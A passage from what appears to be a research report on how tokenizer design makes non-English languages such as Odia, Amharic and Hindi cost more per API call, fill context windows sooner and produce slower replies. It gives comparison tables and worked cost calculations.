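Smaller languages of north India also benefit from sharing a script with a larger one. Magahi and Bhojpuri have little text of their own, but they use Devanagari, as Hindi does, and their token premiums on o200k_base are 1.71 and 1.77, compared with 1.57 for Hindi. All ten Devanagari entries in the comparison fall between 1.57 and 2.20.

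### The same language in two scripts

Comparing Odia with Bengali still mixes script with language. A cleaner test keeps the language and changes only the letters.

Somide planned two comparisons of scripts for African languages, but neither fully succeeded. The first compared Bambara, a language of Mali written in Latin letters, with N'Ko, a script used for closely related languages. On o200k_base, Bambara takes 2.41 tokens per word and N'Ko takes 10.87, or 4.5 times as many. But FLORES-200 treats N'Ko as a separate language, so some of the gap could come from differences in words and grammar. The second would have compared Hausa in Latin letters with Hausa in Ajami, an Arabic-based script, but Somide found no parallel Ajami text. Somide's advice to developers still lists an unmeasured premium of about 8 for Hausa in Ajami. Urdu, also written in Arabic letters, has a premium of only 1.66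 on o200k_base, so the estimate may be far too high.

Arimbur and colleagues used a better dataset, Dakshina, which has about 10,000 Wikipedia passages in each of 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers rewrote every passage in Latin letters, so the wording is identical in both versions. The table shows the tokens for the romanised version divided by the tokens for the original, so a figure below 1 means that the romanised version needs fewer tokens.

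| Tokenizer | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o (o200k_base) | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Writing Telugu in Latin letters cut its token count by three quarters on GPT-4's tokenizer. On o200k_base, the choice of script makes little difference for most of the languages tested, and on the Sarvam tokenizers, Latin letters take more tokens. Romanised Hindi takes 76% more tokens than Hindi in Devanagari on Sarvam-1, even though it should take fewer bytes.

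The exceptions have the same cause. Sarvam AI built its tokenizers for India, and Sinhala, a Sri Lankan language, takes five to seven times as many tokens on them in its own script as in Latin letters. Sarvam-1 also handles Arabic letters badly. Speakers of everyday Hindi and Urdu can understand one another, yet Sarvam-1's premium is 1.14 for Hindi and 7.41 for Urdu. Its premium for Kashmiri is 1.74 in Devanagari and 7.25 in Arabic letters.

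Text in a given script takes more tokens when the tokenizer has few entries for that script. The Dakshina dataset contains careful, formal text, and people who type Hindi in Latin letters to their friends spell less consistently, so the exact token ratios measured on it may not hold for chat messages.

### Latin letters with a premium

A language written in Latin letters can still need many tokens. Mizo, which has little text online, needs roughly twice as many tokens as English, even on the tokenizers for Indian languages that Arimbur and colleagues measured. The tokenizers split Mizo into pieces learned from English and other languages with the same alphabet, and those pieces are often short. No tokenizer in the comparison seems to have learned much Mizo, so the data can't show how low its token count could go relative to English.

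Yoruba's spelling also adds bytes, because it uses accents for tone and dots under some letters. The word *ọjọ́* ("day") has three letters but takes nine bytes in UTF-8, as many as the Amharic greeting ሰላም. The *j* takes one byte, each dotted *ọ* takes three, and the accent on the last one takes two more. Yoruba therefore averages more than one byte per character, although its letters are Latin.

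A vocabulary with enough Yoruba entries can prevent much of the increase in tokens. Somide measured a Yoruba premium per word of 2.55 on GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.85 on o200k_base and 1.36 on the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open model whose training text covered 46 natural languages. When Ahia and colleagues ranked languages by their share of BLOOM's training text, those with more text generally needed fewer tokens, though Arabic was an exception. The link was much weaker on ChatGPT's tokenizer, where script mattered more.

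### Long words and short words

Zulu, Xhosa and Hausa all use Latin letters and hardly any accents, but on o200k_base Zulu takes 2.75 tokens per word, Xhosa 2.70 and Hausa 1.65. Somide attributes the gap to word structure. A Zulu or Xhosa verb occurs in so many forms that each full form is rare, and the tokenizer usually splits it into several tokens.

The explanation is reasonable, but the per-word figures exaggerate the effect. Sesotho is a Bantu language with a grammar similar to Zulu's, yet it takes only 1.70 tokens per word. Somide suggests that its word structure is simpler. Spelling is a more likely reason, because Sesotho puts spaces between elements that Zulu joins. "I love her" is *ngiyamthanda* in Zulu and *ke a mo rata* in Sesotho. If each sentence took five tokens, Zulu would have five tokens per word and Sesotho 1.25, but the sentences would cost the same.

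Counts over whole sentences give a better idea of the effect of word structure. In Silfverström's figures for GPT-6.1 Sol, Finnish, another language with many word endings, has a premium of 1.56, and Swedish has one of 1.35. Both use Latin letters and have a lot of text online, so word structure probably explains some of this gap, but it is far smaller than the per-word gap between Zulu and Hausa.

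Short words also raise the token count. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging and do not merge across those spaces, so each word needs at least one token, however common the phrase. On such a tokenizer, *Ke a mo rata* needs at least four tokens, while a large enough vocabulary could include *ngiyamthanda* as a single token.

The same preliminary step can do more damage in South Asian scripts. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* cites research showing that many common splitting rules cut Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala text below the level of a written character. In Devanagari, for instance, a vowel after a consonant is usually written as a mark attached to it, and Unicode does not class these marks as letters. A rule that matches unbroken runs of letters therefore cuts the word at the mark, and no later merge can rejoin the parts, even if the training corpus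 contains more Hindi text.

Merging also rarely produces pieces that match the meaningful parts of words. Arimbur and colleagues compared token boundaries with experts' divisions of about 60,000 Hindi and 42,000 Marathi words into stems and endings. With every tokenizer, at most 35% of the cuts inside words fell where one of these parts ended. BPE builds tokens from frequent sequences, which may straddle a stem and its ending.

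### Giving every language the same terms

Comparisons between commercial tokenizers can't fully separate the effects of a language's own properties from those of its share of the training text, because developers choose that text. Two groups of researchers trained their own tokenizers to control for that share.

Ahia and colleagues trained byte-level BPE tokenizers with 5,000 to 50,000 entries on parallel text in one language per script, so every language contributed the same content. They then counted the tokens per sentence in that text. The counts differed between languages at every vocabulary size. Most scripts needed many more tokens when the vocabulary was small, while Latin and Hangul, the Korean script, were less sensitive. Part of the reason is probably that a tokenizer has to use merges to assemble three-byte characters before it can join them into longer pieces. But Hangul's characters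 also take three bytes, so byte length can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment showed that equal training text does not produce equal token counts, but its largest vocabulary was only a quarter the size of o200k_base's. It also used the same vocabulary size for all the languages, although they were in very different positions in that respect.

A much larger experiment, in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (NeurIPS 2025), gave each language its own tokenizer, so none had to share a vocabulary with English. The researchers trained each one on 300 megabytes of text in that language and varied the vocabulary from about 8,000 to 262,000 entries. Token counts for the same FLORES-200 sentences still varied widely, and English had one of the lowest. Giving languages with longer byte sequences more training text made no measurable difference.

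The researchers looked for properties that went along with high token counts at a vocabulary of 65,536 entries. Three stood out:

| Property | Share of the variation between languages it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the tokens in the training text and in the test sentences | 24% |
| Average length of the tokens that the test sentences use | 17% |
| Proportion of spaces in the text | 16% |
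| All three together | 30% |

The shares overlap, and about 70% of the variation remains unexplained. A correlation also doesn't show what changing the property would do, so the researchers changed three things in turn.

Researchers tested whether mismatched training text raises token counts. For seven languages with especially high counts, including Burmese, Khmer, Maltese and Japanese, they retrained the tokenizers on text with English translations. Token counts fell by about 1% on average, mostly at the smallest vocabulary size, and the researchers conclude that the mismatch is not a meaningful cause. However, the new text did not overlap significantly more with the test sentences than the old text had, which weakens this conclusion.

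**Vocabulary size.** Larger vocabularies lowered token counts for every language, but the spread between languages was no smaller at 262,000 entries than at 8,000. The researchers then estimated the vocabulary size each language would need to reach a common token count, and trained tokenizers of those sizes. The variance of the counts fell to about 15% of what it had been with equal vocabularies. Some of the improvement comes from giving languages like English a small vocabulary, so that they use more tokens than they would with a larger one.

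The researchers also trained tokenizers that can merge across spaces, so a common phrase such as "of the" can become one token. At every vocabulary size tested, these tokenizers needed fewer tokens on average, and their token counts varied less between languages. The proportion of spaces in a text still predicted its token count at most sizes, so merging across spaces reduced the disadvantage of languages with many short words but did not remove it.

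After the changes to vocabulary sizes and spaces, the length of the text relative to English and the number of bytes per character still had a significant effect. These are the two ratios in the formula that do not depend on the vocabulary.

The study required 300 megabytes of text per language, which excluded N'Ko, Santali, Shan and Odia. It therefore helps explain differences among languages that have a reasonable amount of text, but provides little evidence about the languages with the highest premiums. The researchers also did not train any language models on these tokenizers.

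### How much of the premium a developer could remove

Comparing tokenizers on the same languages gives a rough measure of how many of the extra tokens, those above the English count, come from tokenizer design. The table compares o200k_base with another existing tokenizer that uses fewer tokens, and the last column shows the share of the extra tokens that the second tokenizer eliminates. The figures for Amharic, Yoruba and N'Ko are per word, and the others are for whole sentences.

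| Language | o200k_base | Better tokenizer | Extra tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santali | 13.72 | 1.81 (Sarvam-30B) | 94% |
| Odia | 5.01 | 1.43 (Sarvam-30B) | 89% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 2.47 (Gemma 4) | 77% |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 1.36 (BLOOM) | 57% |
| Marathi | 1.82 | 1.39 (Sarvam-30B) | 52% |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 1.31 (Sarvam-30B) | 46% |
| N'Ko | 8.92 | 5.96 (Qwen 3) | 37% |
| Mizo | 1.81 | 1.78 (Sarvam-30B) | 4% |

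The first three languages have very high premiums on o200k_base, and at least three quarters of their extra tokens come from the choice of vocabulary. For Hindi and Marathi, the share is about half. The shares for N'Ko and Mizo are low, but no tokenizer in these comparisons covers either language well, so the low shares don't show that the premiums are inherent to the languages. Santali's premium would have looked just as unavoidable before Sarvam-30B.

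Current tokenizers that cover an Indian language well still need about 20% to 60% more tokens for it than for English. It is unclear how much of this gap further work could remove. Part of it arises because almost every vocabulary gives a large share of its entries to English, which reduces the number of tokens English needs. Part comes from translation, which can lengthen a text.

The rest comes from differences in length in characters and in bytes per character. Researchers have proposed replacing UTF-8 in tokenizers with an encoding that gives every character the same number of units, which would remove the difference in bytes but not the difference in length. The Amharic version of CLEAR Global's sentence has a third fewer characters than the English one, so if that sentence is typical, Amharic's length would be an advantage.

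## What one prompted message costs

On OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, Odia text takes five times as many tokens as the same text in English. An Odia speaker's bill may not be five times as high, because a call usually includes some text that stays in English whatever language the user writes in, and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

### The parts of a call

| Part of the call | Price | Usual language |
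|---|---|---|
| System instructions | input | often English |
| Worked examples | input | usually the user's |
| Retrieved documents | input | the documents' own |
| Earlier messages | input | the user's |
| New question | input | the user's |
| Reasoning | output | often English |
| Answer | output | usually the user's |

System instructions are text that the developer's software puts at the start of every request, for example to set a bot's rules and tone. Retrieved documents are passages that the software looks up, for example in a help centre, and pastes into the prompt so the model can answer from them.

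The token premium *P* multiplies only the parts in the user's language:

> cost = input price × (F_in + P × U_in) + output price × (F_out + P × U_out)

F is the number of tokens in the parts that stay the same for every user, and U is the number of tokens the remaining parts would take in English. *Artificial Effort* (2026) calculates the cost of a model's calls in the same way, adding reasoning and answer tokens together as output, but it has no term for language.

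Dividing this cost by the cost of the same call in English gives a shorter formula:

> cost ratio = 1 + s × (P − 1)

Here *s* is the share of the English bill spent on text that would be in the user's language. If all the text is in the user's language, *s* is 1 and the cost ratio equals the premium. If half the English bill is spent on fixed text that stays in English, *s* is 0.5, and a premium of 5 gives a cost ratio of 3.

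A health service might use GPT-4o to answer questions from a leaflet. In English, the leaflet takes 2,000 tokens, the question 100 and the answer 150. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens, according to Roy and colleagues, and $10 per million output tokens, according to Arimbur and colleagues. For a language with a premium of 7, close to Amharic's, the call costs 2.6 times as much as in English if the leaflet stays in English, and 7 times as much if the leaflet is also in the user's language.

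### A support bot in Marathi and Odia

Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats. Each chat in English uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. On GPT-4o, the 80 million input tokens cost $200 and the 40 million output tokens cost $400. The $600 total is INR 56,640 at the exchange rate of 5 November 2026.

The Odia version of the service would cost INR 283,601, the Marathi one INR 102,829 and the Hindi one INR 89,145. Santali is not in the paper's cost table, but at its premium of 13.72 the service would cost about INR 777,000.

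These estimates use invented chat lengths. They assume that the bot replies in the customer's language and that support conversations have the same premium as the formal sentences in FLORES-200. They also assume that replies have the same premium as questions, although a model may well write a shorter or longer answer in Odia than in English. Arimbur and colleagues used standard list prices and left out taxes, discounts and the few formatting tokens around each message.

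Their figure for Hinglish, INR 72,600, is lower than the one for Hindi, probably because it is based on social media posts that are informal and full of English words. Writing Hindi in Latin letters does not by itself lower the cost on this tokenizer.

Arimbur and colleagues also point out that a fixed English system prompt would shrink the gap. If 500 of the 800 input tokens are English instructions, those 500 cost $1.25 per thousand chats whatever the chat's language. The premium then applies to only 79% of the English bill, and the Odia bill is about 4.2 times the English one instead of 5.0. For Marathi, the ratio falls from 1.82 to about 1.65.

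The instructions make up more than 40% of the tokens in an English chat but only about a fifth of the cost, because an output token costs four times as much as an input token. The language of the reply therefore affects the cost more than the language of the instructions. With the same English instructions and replies in English, an Odia chat would cost only 1.5 times as much as an English one, but many customers could not read the replies.

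Some published surcharges also look small because they leave out the price of output. Roy and colleagues put the extra cost of Yoruba on GPT-4o at $0.18 per thousand calls, but that estimate covers only input, and their tutoring items average about 50 tokens in English. A Yoruba reply as long as the item would add another $0.72 per thousand calls.

### Examples on every call

The alternative to sending examples with every call is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task so that the prompt no longer needs them.

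Suppose a shop sorts 100,000 customer messages into complaints and questions. Each prompt contains 100 tokens of English instructions, five examples and the new message, and the reply is one word. Each example, like the message, would be 60 tokens long in English. The table compares the input cost on GPT-4o with the input cost of a fine-tuned model that has the same price per token but needs only the message.

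| | English | Odia | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five examples | $115 | $476 | $361 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, message only | $15 | $75 | $60 | 5.0 |

Prompting has the lower ratio because its instructions are in English. But the Odia shop pays $361 more than the English one with prompting and only $60 more with fine-tuning. Each example in the prompt adds to the difference on every call.

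Training also costs more in a low-resource language, but the shop pays for it only once. Two thousand Odia messages of this length come to about 600,000 tokens, as many as the five examples use in 400 calls. If training went through the messages three times and a training token cost ten times as much as an input token, training would cost as much as sending the examples in 12,000 calls. Providers may also charge more per token for running a fine-tuned model, which would reduce the saving. A shop working in a low-resource language may not have 2,000 labelled messages, in which case it has little choice but to prompt.

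The examples do not always improve the answers. Ovcharov had seven models sort short texts in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech into seven topics, with and without one example per topic. With examples, average accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 and fell by 8.4 for Llama 4 Maverick. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B gained 3.2 points on these texts but lost 26 on Ukrainian legal documents. A developer working in a language with a high premium therefore has good reason to test whether the examples help before paying for them 100,000 times.

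### Long conversations

Each request resends the earlier messages, so the input grows with every exchange. The table shows the cost, at GPT-4o's prices, of a conversation with 100 tokens in each user message and 200 in each reply, counted in English and without system instructions.

| Exchanges | Input tokens billed in English | Cost in English | Cost in Odia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 cents | 1.1 cents | 0.9 cents |
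| 5 | 3,500 | 1.9 cents | 9.4 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 10 | 14,500 | 5.6 cents | 28.2 cents | 22.6 cents |
| 20 | 59,000 | 18.8 cents | 93.9 cents | 75.2 cents |

The Odia conversation costs five times as much as the English one at every length. But the price difference is 25 times as large after ten exchanges as after one, because the number of re-sent tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of exchanges.

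When every request includes 500 tokens of English instructions, the ratio also rises during the conversation. The first exchange costs 3.6 times as much in Odia as in English and the tenth costs 4.5 times as much, because the instructions make up less of the prompt as the conversation grows.

Measured costs are less regular. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain other words, in English and 29 other languages. Each model played 400 rounds per language (380 in Chinese), and the researchers priced the recorded tokens at July 2026 rates. The median non-English language cost 31% more than English. The English run cost $24.70 on GPT-5.4 and $30.60 on Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the costs of some other runs relative to those.

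| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| Swedish | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Finnish | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| Latvian | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| Lithuanian | 2.17 | 2.79 |
| Irish | 2.18 | 2.70 |

Hakimov and colleagues paid 22% more to run GPT-5.4 in Finnish than in English, 26% more in Estonian and 34% more in Maltese. They write that speakers of these languages spend roughly twice as much as English speakers for the same task, but they infer this from tokens per word. Counting tokens per word overstates the extra cost for Finnish, and game prompts probably also contain grids, labels and formatting that take the same number of tokens in every language.

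Tokenization can't explain why the Lithuanian games cost so much. Latvian, a related language, takes slightly more tokens per word in Ovcharov's measurements, yet the Lithuanian games cost 1.7 times as much as the Latvian ones on GPT-5.4. The Portuguese games cost more than the Finnish ones on the same model, although Portuguese needs only about half as many tokens per word. The games may have run longer in some languages. Each language also had only one run, and a game that ends early because the model broke the rules uses fewer tokens and so looks cheaper.

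### What cached prompts change

OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on GPT-6 Astra. The table shows what 1,000 chats cost when that rate is applied to the support bot's English instructions, alongside the earlier variants. All other prices are GPT-4o's.

| Support bot | English | Odia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the customer's language | $6.00 | $30.06 | 5.0 |
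| 500 tokens of English instructions | $6.00 | $25.05 | 4.2 |
| The same, with the instructions cached | $4.88 | $23.92 | 4.9 |
| English instructions and English replies, no caching | $6.00 | $9.01 | 1.5 |

Caching the instructions saves $1.13 per thousand chats in both languages, which is 19% of the English bill and 4% of the Odia bill. This raises the ratio of the Odia bill to the English bill almost back to the full premium, because caching removes nearly all of the cost that the two languages shared.

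Caching the conversation history saves Odia speakers more money than English speakers, because the history takes more tokens in Odia. In the ten-exchange conversation without instructions, 13,500 of the 14,500 English input tokens are repeats. If all repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the difference between the English and Odia bills falls from 22.6 to 10.4 cents, but the Odia bill is still 5 times the English one.

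This calculation leaves out the cost of storing the text. Anthropic charges 25% extra to store text for five minutes, which pays off if even one other request reuses the text in that time. A bot with thousands of English-speaking customers will nearly always get such a request. But a bot that keeps a separate set of examples for each language may get only a few Odia messages an hour, and its developer would then repeatedly pay the surcharge without getting the discount. The developer can avoid the surcharge by leaving caching off for Odia, but then pays full price for the examples.

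### Reasoning tokens

When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning can cost far more than the question and answer together. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the PISA school tests, in official translations into 43 languages. Each answer was a single letter. GPT-5.1 averaged about 570 input tokens per question, and its output averaged 11 tokens with reasoning off and about 690 at the highest reasoning setting. At $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, prices that match the study's total, reasoning made up almost 90% of the cost at the highest setting.

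The cost ratio between languages therefore depends heavily on which language the model reasons in. Suppose that the support bot runs on GPT-5, which has the same prices and uses o200k_base, and generates 1,000 reasoning tokens per chat:

| Reasoning | English chat | Odia chat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 5.0 |
| 1,000 tokens, always in English | 1.5 cents | 3.5 cents | 2.3 |
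| The same reasoning, in the customer's language | 1.5 cents | 7.5 cents | 5.0 |

When the model reasons in English, the ratio of Odia to English cost falls by more than half, but an Odia chat still costs 2 cents more than an English one, the same difference as without reasoning. If the model reasons in Odia, the difference triples to 6 cents.

Open models, whose reasoning researchers can read, have mostly reasoned in English. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), a model instructed to think in French still thought in English 97% of the time on French questions. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, found Japanese in only 33% to 43% of the reasoning that Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B produced for Japanese questions. Those figures overstate how much it reasoned in Japanese, because one character of hiragana, a Japanese script, was enough to count.

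Other models switch languages. *HealMed* (2026) found that the visible reasoning of a medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, was mostly in Japanese for seven of nine Japanese questions but in English for all seven Thai ones, though these samples are very small. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reasoning models on mathematics problems in 18 less well-served languages, including Odia and Amharic, and also reported that some models reasoned in English and others in the language of the problem.

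The language a model reasons in can even change between two runs of the same question. When Sapenov and Savelka asked Claude to write out its reasoning, it reasoned about one Kazakh question in Russian the first time and in Kazakh the second. For an Icelandic question, it used English once and Icelandic once. The cost of the same prompt can therefore vary between runs by more than the usual differences in length would cause.

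The number of reasoning tokens matters as well as their language. *PolyMath* (2025), a set of mathematics problems in 18 languages, showed only small differences between languages in how long reasoning models thought, and much larger ones for models without a separate reasoning stage. If that held generally, reasoning would mostly dilute the premium. Sapenov and Savelka's results are less favourable:

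- On the Claude models, Thai took 2.71 times as many input tokens as English and 2.01 times as many output tokens, and cost 2.22 times as much. Across the 43 languages, the amount of output followed the amount of input almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.95.
- On GPT-5.1 the correlation was only 0.33. Greek had the highest input premium, 1.84, and cost 1.69 times as much as German. Input made up only about 28% of the total bill, so most of the difference between Greek and German probably came from longer output.

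GPT-5.1 did not show its reasoning, so it is unclear whether its reasoning for Greek prompts was longer because it was in Greek or because the model took more steps. Customers can't tell either, since the bill lists the number of hidden tokens but not their language.

*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) found that a small Qwen model generated more reasoning tokens when it translated into languages that use little of its vocabulary. Users of those languages would then pay for extra reasoning as well as the premium for the text. *EfficientXLang* (2025), however, found that reasoning in languages other than English took fewer tokens on several sets of mathematics problems, often with the same accuracy, so reasoning in another language doesn't have to cost more. That result is more likely to hold for languages that the tokenizer covers well than for Odia or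 Santali, where the model would have to shorten its reasoning to a fifth or less of the English length to use as few tokens.

Developers may also deliberately move away from English reasoning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues that a Greek user should be able to read the model's reasoning, and treats an English trace as a defect. It notes that DeepSeek rewarded R1 during training for reasoning in the language of the prompt, which slightly reduced its performance. Users can then check the reasoning, but they also pay the premium on it, and reasoning is often the largest part of the bill.

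### Price differences between models

The choice of model can matter more than the language. Arimbur and colleagues calculated the support bot's monthly bill on several models, in thousands of rupees:

| Language | Sarvam 105B | DeepSeek Flash | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.6 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 56.6 |
| Hindi | 4.7 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 89.1 |
| Bengali | 4.4 | 13.8 | 16.2 | 97.3 |
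| Telugu | 5.2 | 25.6 | 18.3 | 109.8 |
| Odia | 5.1 | 37.9 | 47.3 | 283.6 |

In English, GPT-4o costs 16 times as much as Sarvam 105B. That ratio is larger than the premium for any Indian language on GPT-4o's tokenizer. In Odia, GPT-4o costs 55 times as much, because Sarvam's model has both a lower price and a lower premium. An Odia chat on GPT-5 mini is cheaper than an English chat on GPT-4o.

The cheapest model can vary by language. DeepSeek Flash costs less than GPT-5 mini in English, Bengali and Odia but more in Hindi and Telugu, because DeepSeek's tokenizer splits text in those two languages into many more pieces. The table uses DeepSeek's peak price. The off-peak price is half that, which makes DeepSeek Flash cheaper in all five languages.

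The figures include only the conversation text, so any reasoning tokens would be extra. Arimbur and colleagues assumed, without checking, that Sarvam's paid service uses the same tokenizer as its openly released model. They did not measure the quality of the answers.

Prices differ even more between large models and small specialised ones. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compares GPT-6.1, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with Jev, a small model for judging answers, which costs $0.042 per million for either. GPT-6.1 therefore costs about 48 times as much for input and 238 times as much for output.

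Somide's main scenario for African languages is a chat service that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output. Somide estimates that this would cost $182,669 a year on GPT-5 in English and $1,345,279 in Amharic. But Somide prices GPT-5 input at $2.50 per million tokens, twice the $1.25 that Arimbur and colleagues list. At the lower price, both bills fall by a tenth, to about $164,000 and $1.21 million. Amharic still costs 7.36 times as much per word, because the price change applies equally to both languages.

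The comparison between models is more reliable because it uses the same Amharic text throughout. Somide estimates that the Amharic service would cost $49,500 a year on Google's Gemma 4, about a twenty-fourth of the corrected GPT-5 figure. Lower prices account for a factor of about eight and the better tokenizer for a factor of three. The tokenizer hardly helps N'Ko, whose premium is almost the same on both models. Moving to Gemma 4 would still cut the N'Ko bill by nearly nine tenths, but it would cut an English service's bill by about the same proportion.

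## Context space, waiting time and energy

A cheaper model lowers the bill for an Amharic service, but it still has to process every extra token. Extra tokens fill the context window sooner, make answers slower and use more electricity, even for people who run a free model on their own computer and pay no per-token fee.

### How much fits in the window

A context window holds the same number of tokens whatever the language, so the amount of content it can hold shrinks as the token premium grows:

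> effective context window = context window ÷ token premium

With the o200k_base tokenizer, Somide counted 7.36 times as many tokens per word in Amharic as in English. A window of 128,000 tokens therefore holds about 14,300 Amharic words, 14% of the 105,000 English words it can hold. Camara's token ratio of 6.8 for whole documents, which does not depend on word counts, gives nearly the same capacity, 15%.

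Somide's formal definition of context capacity is less reliable because it counts how many characters fit in the window, not how much content. In the sentence that CLEAR Global translated, English averaged 5.3 characters per token and Amharic 0.59, which would put Amharic's capacity at 11% of English's. But the Amharic version needs a third fewer characters to express the same thing. The sentence takes 13 tokens in English and 78 in Amharic, so the window holds 17% as many copies of the Amharic version.

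Roy and colleagues applied the formula above to their Python tutoring material. As an added illustration, the last column of the table shows roughly how many past lessons a tutoring program could keep in the context window if each lesson had 20 exchanges and took 6,000 tokens in English.

| Language | Token ratio on o200k_base | 128,000 tokens hold as much as | Past lessons that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
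| English | 1.00 | 128,000 English tokens | 21 |
| Arabic | 1.44 | 89,148 | 15 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 81,967 | 14 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 74,461 | 12 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 61,121 | 10 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 53,951 | 9 |

Some open models that a school could run offline do much worse. The Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B tokenizers use about 4.5 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English, so a window of the same size would hold fewer than five lessons.

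IT之家 quotes Pratyush Choudhury, co-founder of an Indian venture fund for AI companies, as saying that a good teacher has to remember a pupil's mistakes and the explanations the pupil has already heard. In some languages, he says, this history soon fills the context window. Tutoring software then has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Either way, it may lose the record that an explanation didn't work, and so repeat it.

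### When a single example did not fit

In 2023 this limit affected even simple tasks, because gpt-3.5-turbo's context window was limited to 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues checked how many examples could fit alongside each test item, using up to 500 items per language for each task. In news summarization, most Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one example.

As a rough calculation, suppose a news article takes 500 tokens in English and 2,500 in Telugu, whose premium was about 5 at the time. Leaving aside the instructions and summaries, the English prompt has room for seven example articles besides the one to summarize. The Telugu prompt doesn't have room for even one example, because two Telugu articles come to 5,000 tokens.

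For most languages, ChatGPT's results improved as Ahia and colleagues added examples, often from the first one. They suspect that Telugu, Amharic and Thai would have benefited too, but they could not test this because the examples didn't fit in the context window. But examples did not help the open model BLOOMZ on any task, and in some cases a single example made its answers much worse because it copied parts of the example into its reply. Telugu speakers therefore lost out only on models that could use examples.

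### Windows of a million tokens

GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens is 256 times as large as gpt-3.5-turbo's. OpenAI's tokenizer has also improved, and Telugu takes about 1.9 times as many tokens as English on o200k_base. Even if Amharic still takes 7.36 times as many tokens as English on GPT-6 Astra, the window would hold the Amharic equivalent of about 143,000 English tokens, enough for hundreds of short news articles. Prompts with a handful of examples now fit in any language.

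Very long documents can still exceed the window. A court file that takes 300,000 tokens in English would take about 470,000 in Hindi at the o200k_base premium, which fits. It would take 1.5 million in Odia and 2.2 million in Amharic, so the software would have to split it. The limit on output is tighter. GPT-6 Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens in one reply, which is about 14,300 words of Amharic. A translator could translate a whole novel into English in one call but would need several calls to translate it into Amharic.

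Retrieval has a similar problem at a much smaller scale. Retrieval software usually cuts documents into pieces of a fixed number of tokens, for example 500, and adds the ten that best match the question to the prompt. With those settings, chosen for English, a piece of Odia text would hold a fifth as much content, the equivalent of about 80 English words. A rule and its exception could easily end up in different pieces. Making the pieces five times as long solves this, but the ten pieces then take 25,000 tokens instead of 5,000.

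Agents, which are programs that let a model take many steps on its own and feed the result of each step back into the prompt, fill the context window fastest. Much of what an agent handles is computer code, error messages and English web pages, which take the same number of tokens whatever language the user speaks. If text in the user's language would make up a fifth of the history's tokens when written in English, and the premium is 5, the whole history is 1.8 times as long as in English. An agent that works through Odia land records has no such English share, so the full premium applies to its history.

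A prompt that fits may still be too long for the model to use well. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues showed that models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near the beginning or end. In *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested models in 26 languages and found that the performance gap between high-resource and low-resource languages widened as prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models have improved a great deal since, so the effect may now be smaller or start at greater lengths. If accuracy still falls beyond some number of tokens, an Amharic document would reach that point with about a seventh of the content of an English one.

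### Waiting for the answer

A model first processes the prompt, handling many tokens in parallel because the whole text is available from the start. It then generates the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A 2,000-token reply takes 2,000 steps, so generation time grows roughly in proportion to the reply's length.

At 100 tokens per second, a 400-token reply in English takes 4 seconds. With a premium of 5, as for Odia on o200k_base, the same reply takes 20 seconds. Somide calculated from token counts, without timing the model, that waiting times on GPT-5 are 7.4 times as long for Amharic as for English, and 8.9 times as long for N'Ko. These figures cover only the generation of text in those languages, not the time for processing the prompt, network delay or any reasoning in English.

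Users do not always notice the difference, because most chat programs display the reply as the model generates it. People read English at about four words per second. At 100 tokens per second on o200k_base, a model produces about 80 English words or 11 Amharic words per second, both faster than most people read. At 20 tokens per second, which is more typical of a model on a laptop, it produces 16 English words or 2.2 Amharic words per second. With Gemma 4's tokenizer, the same rate would produce 6.6 Amharic words per second.

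Reasoning makes the delay more noticeable because the answer doesn't start until the reasoning finishes. At 100 tokens per second, 1,000 reasoning tokens take 10 seconds. If the model reasoned in Odia instead, the same reasoning would take 50 seconds.

### Sixteen times slower

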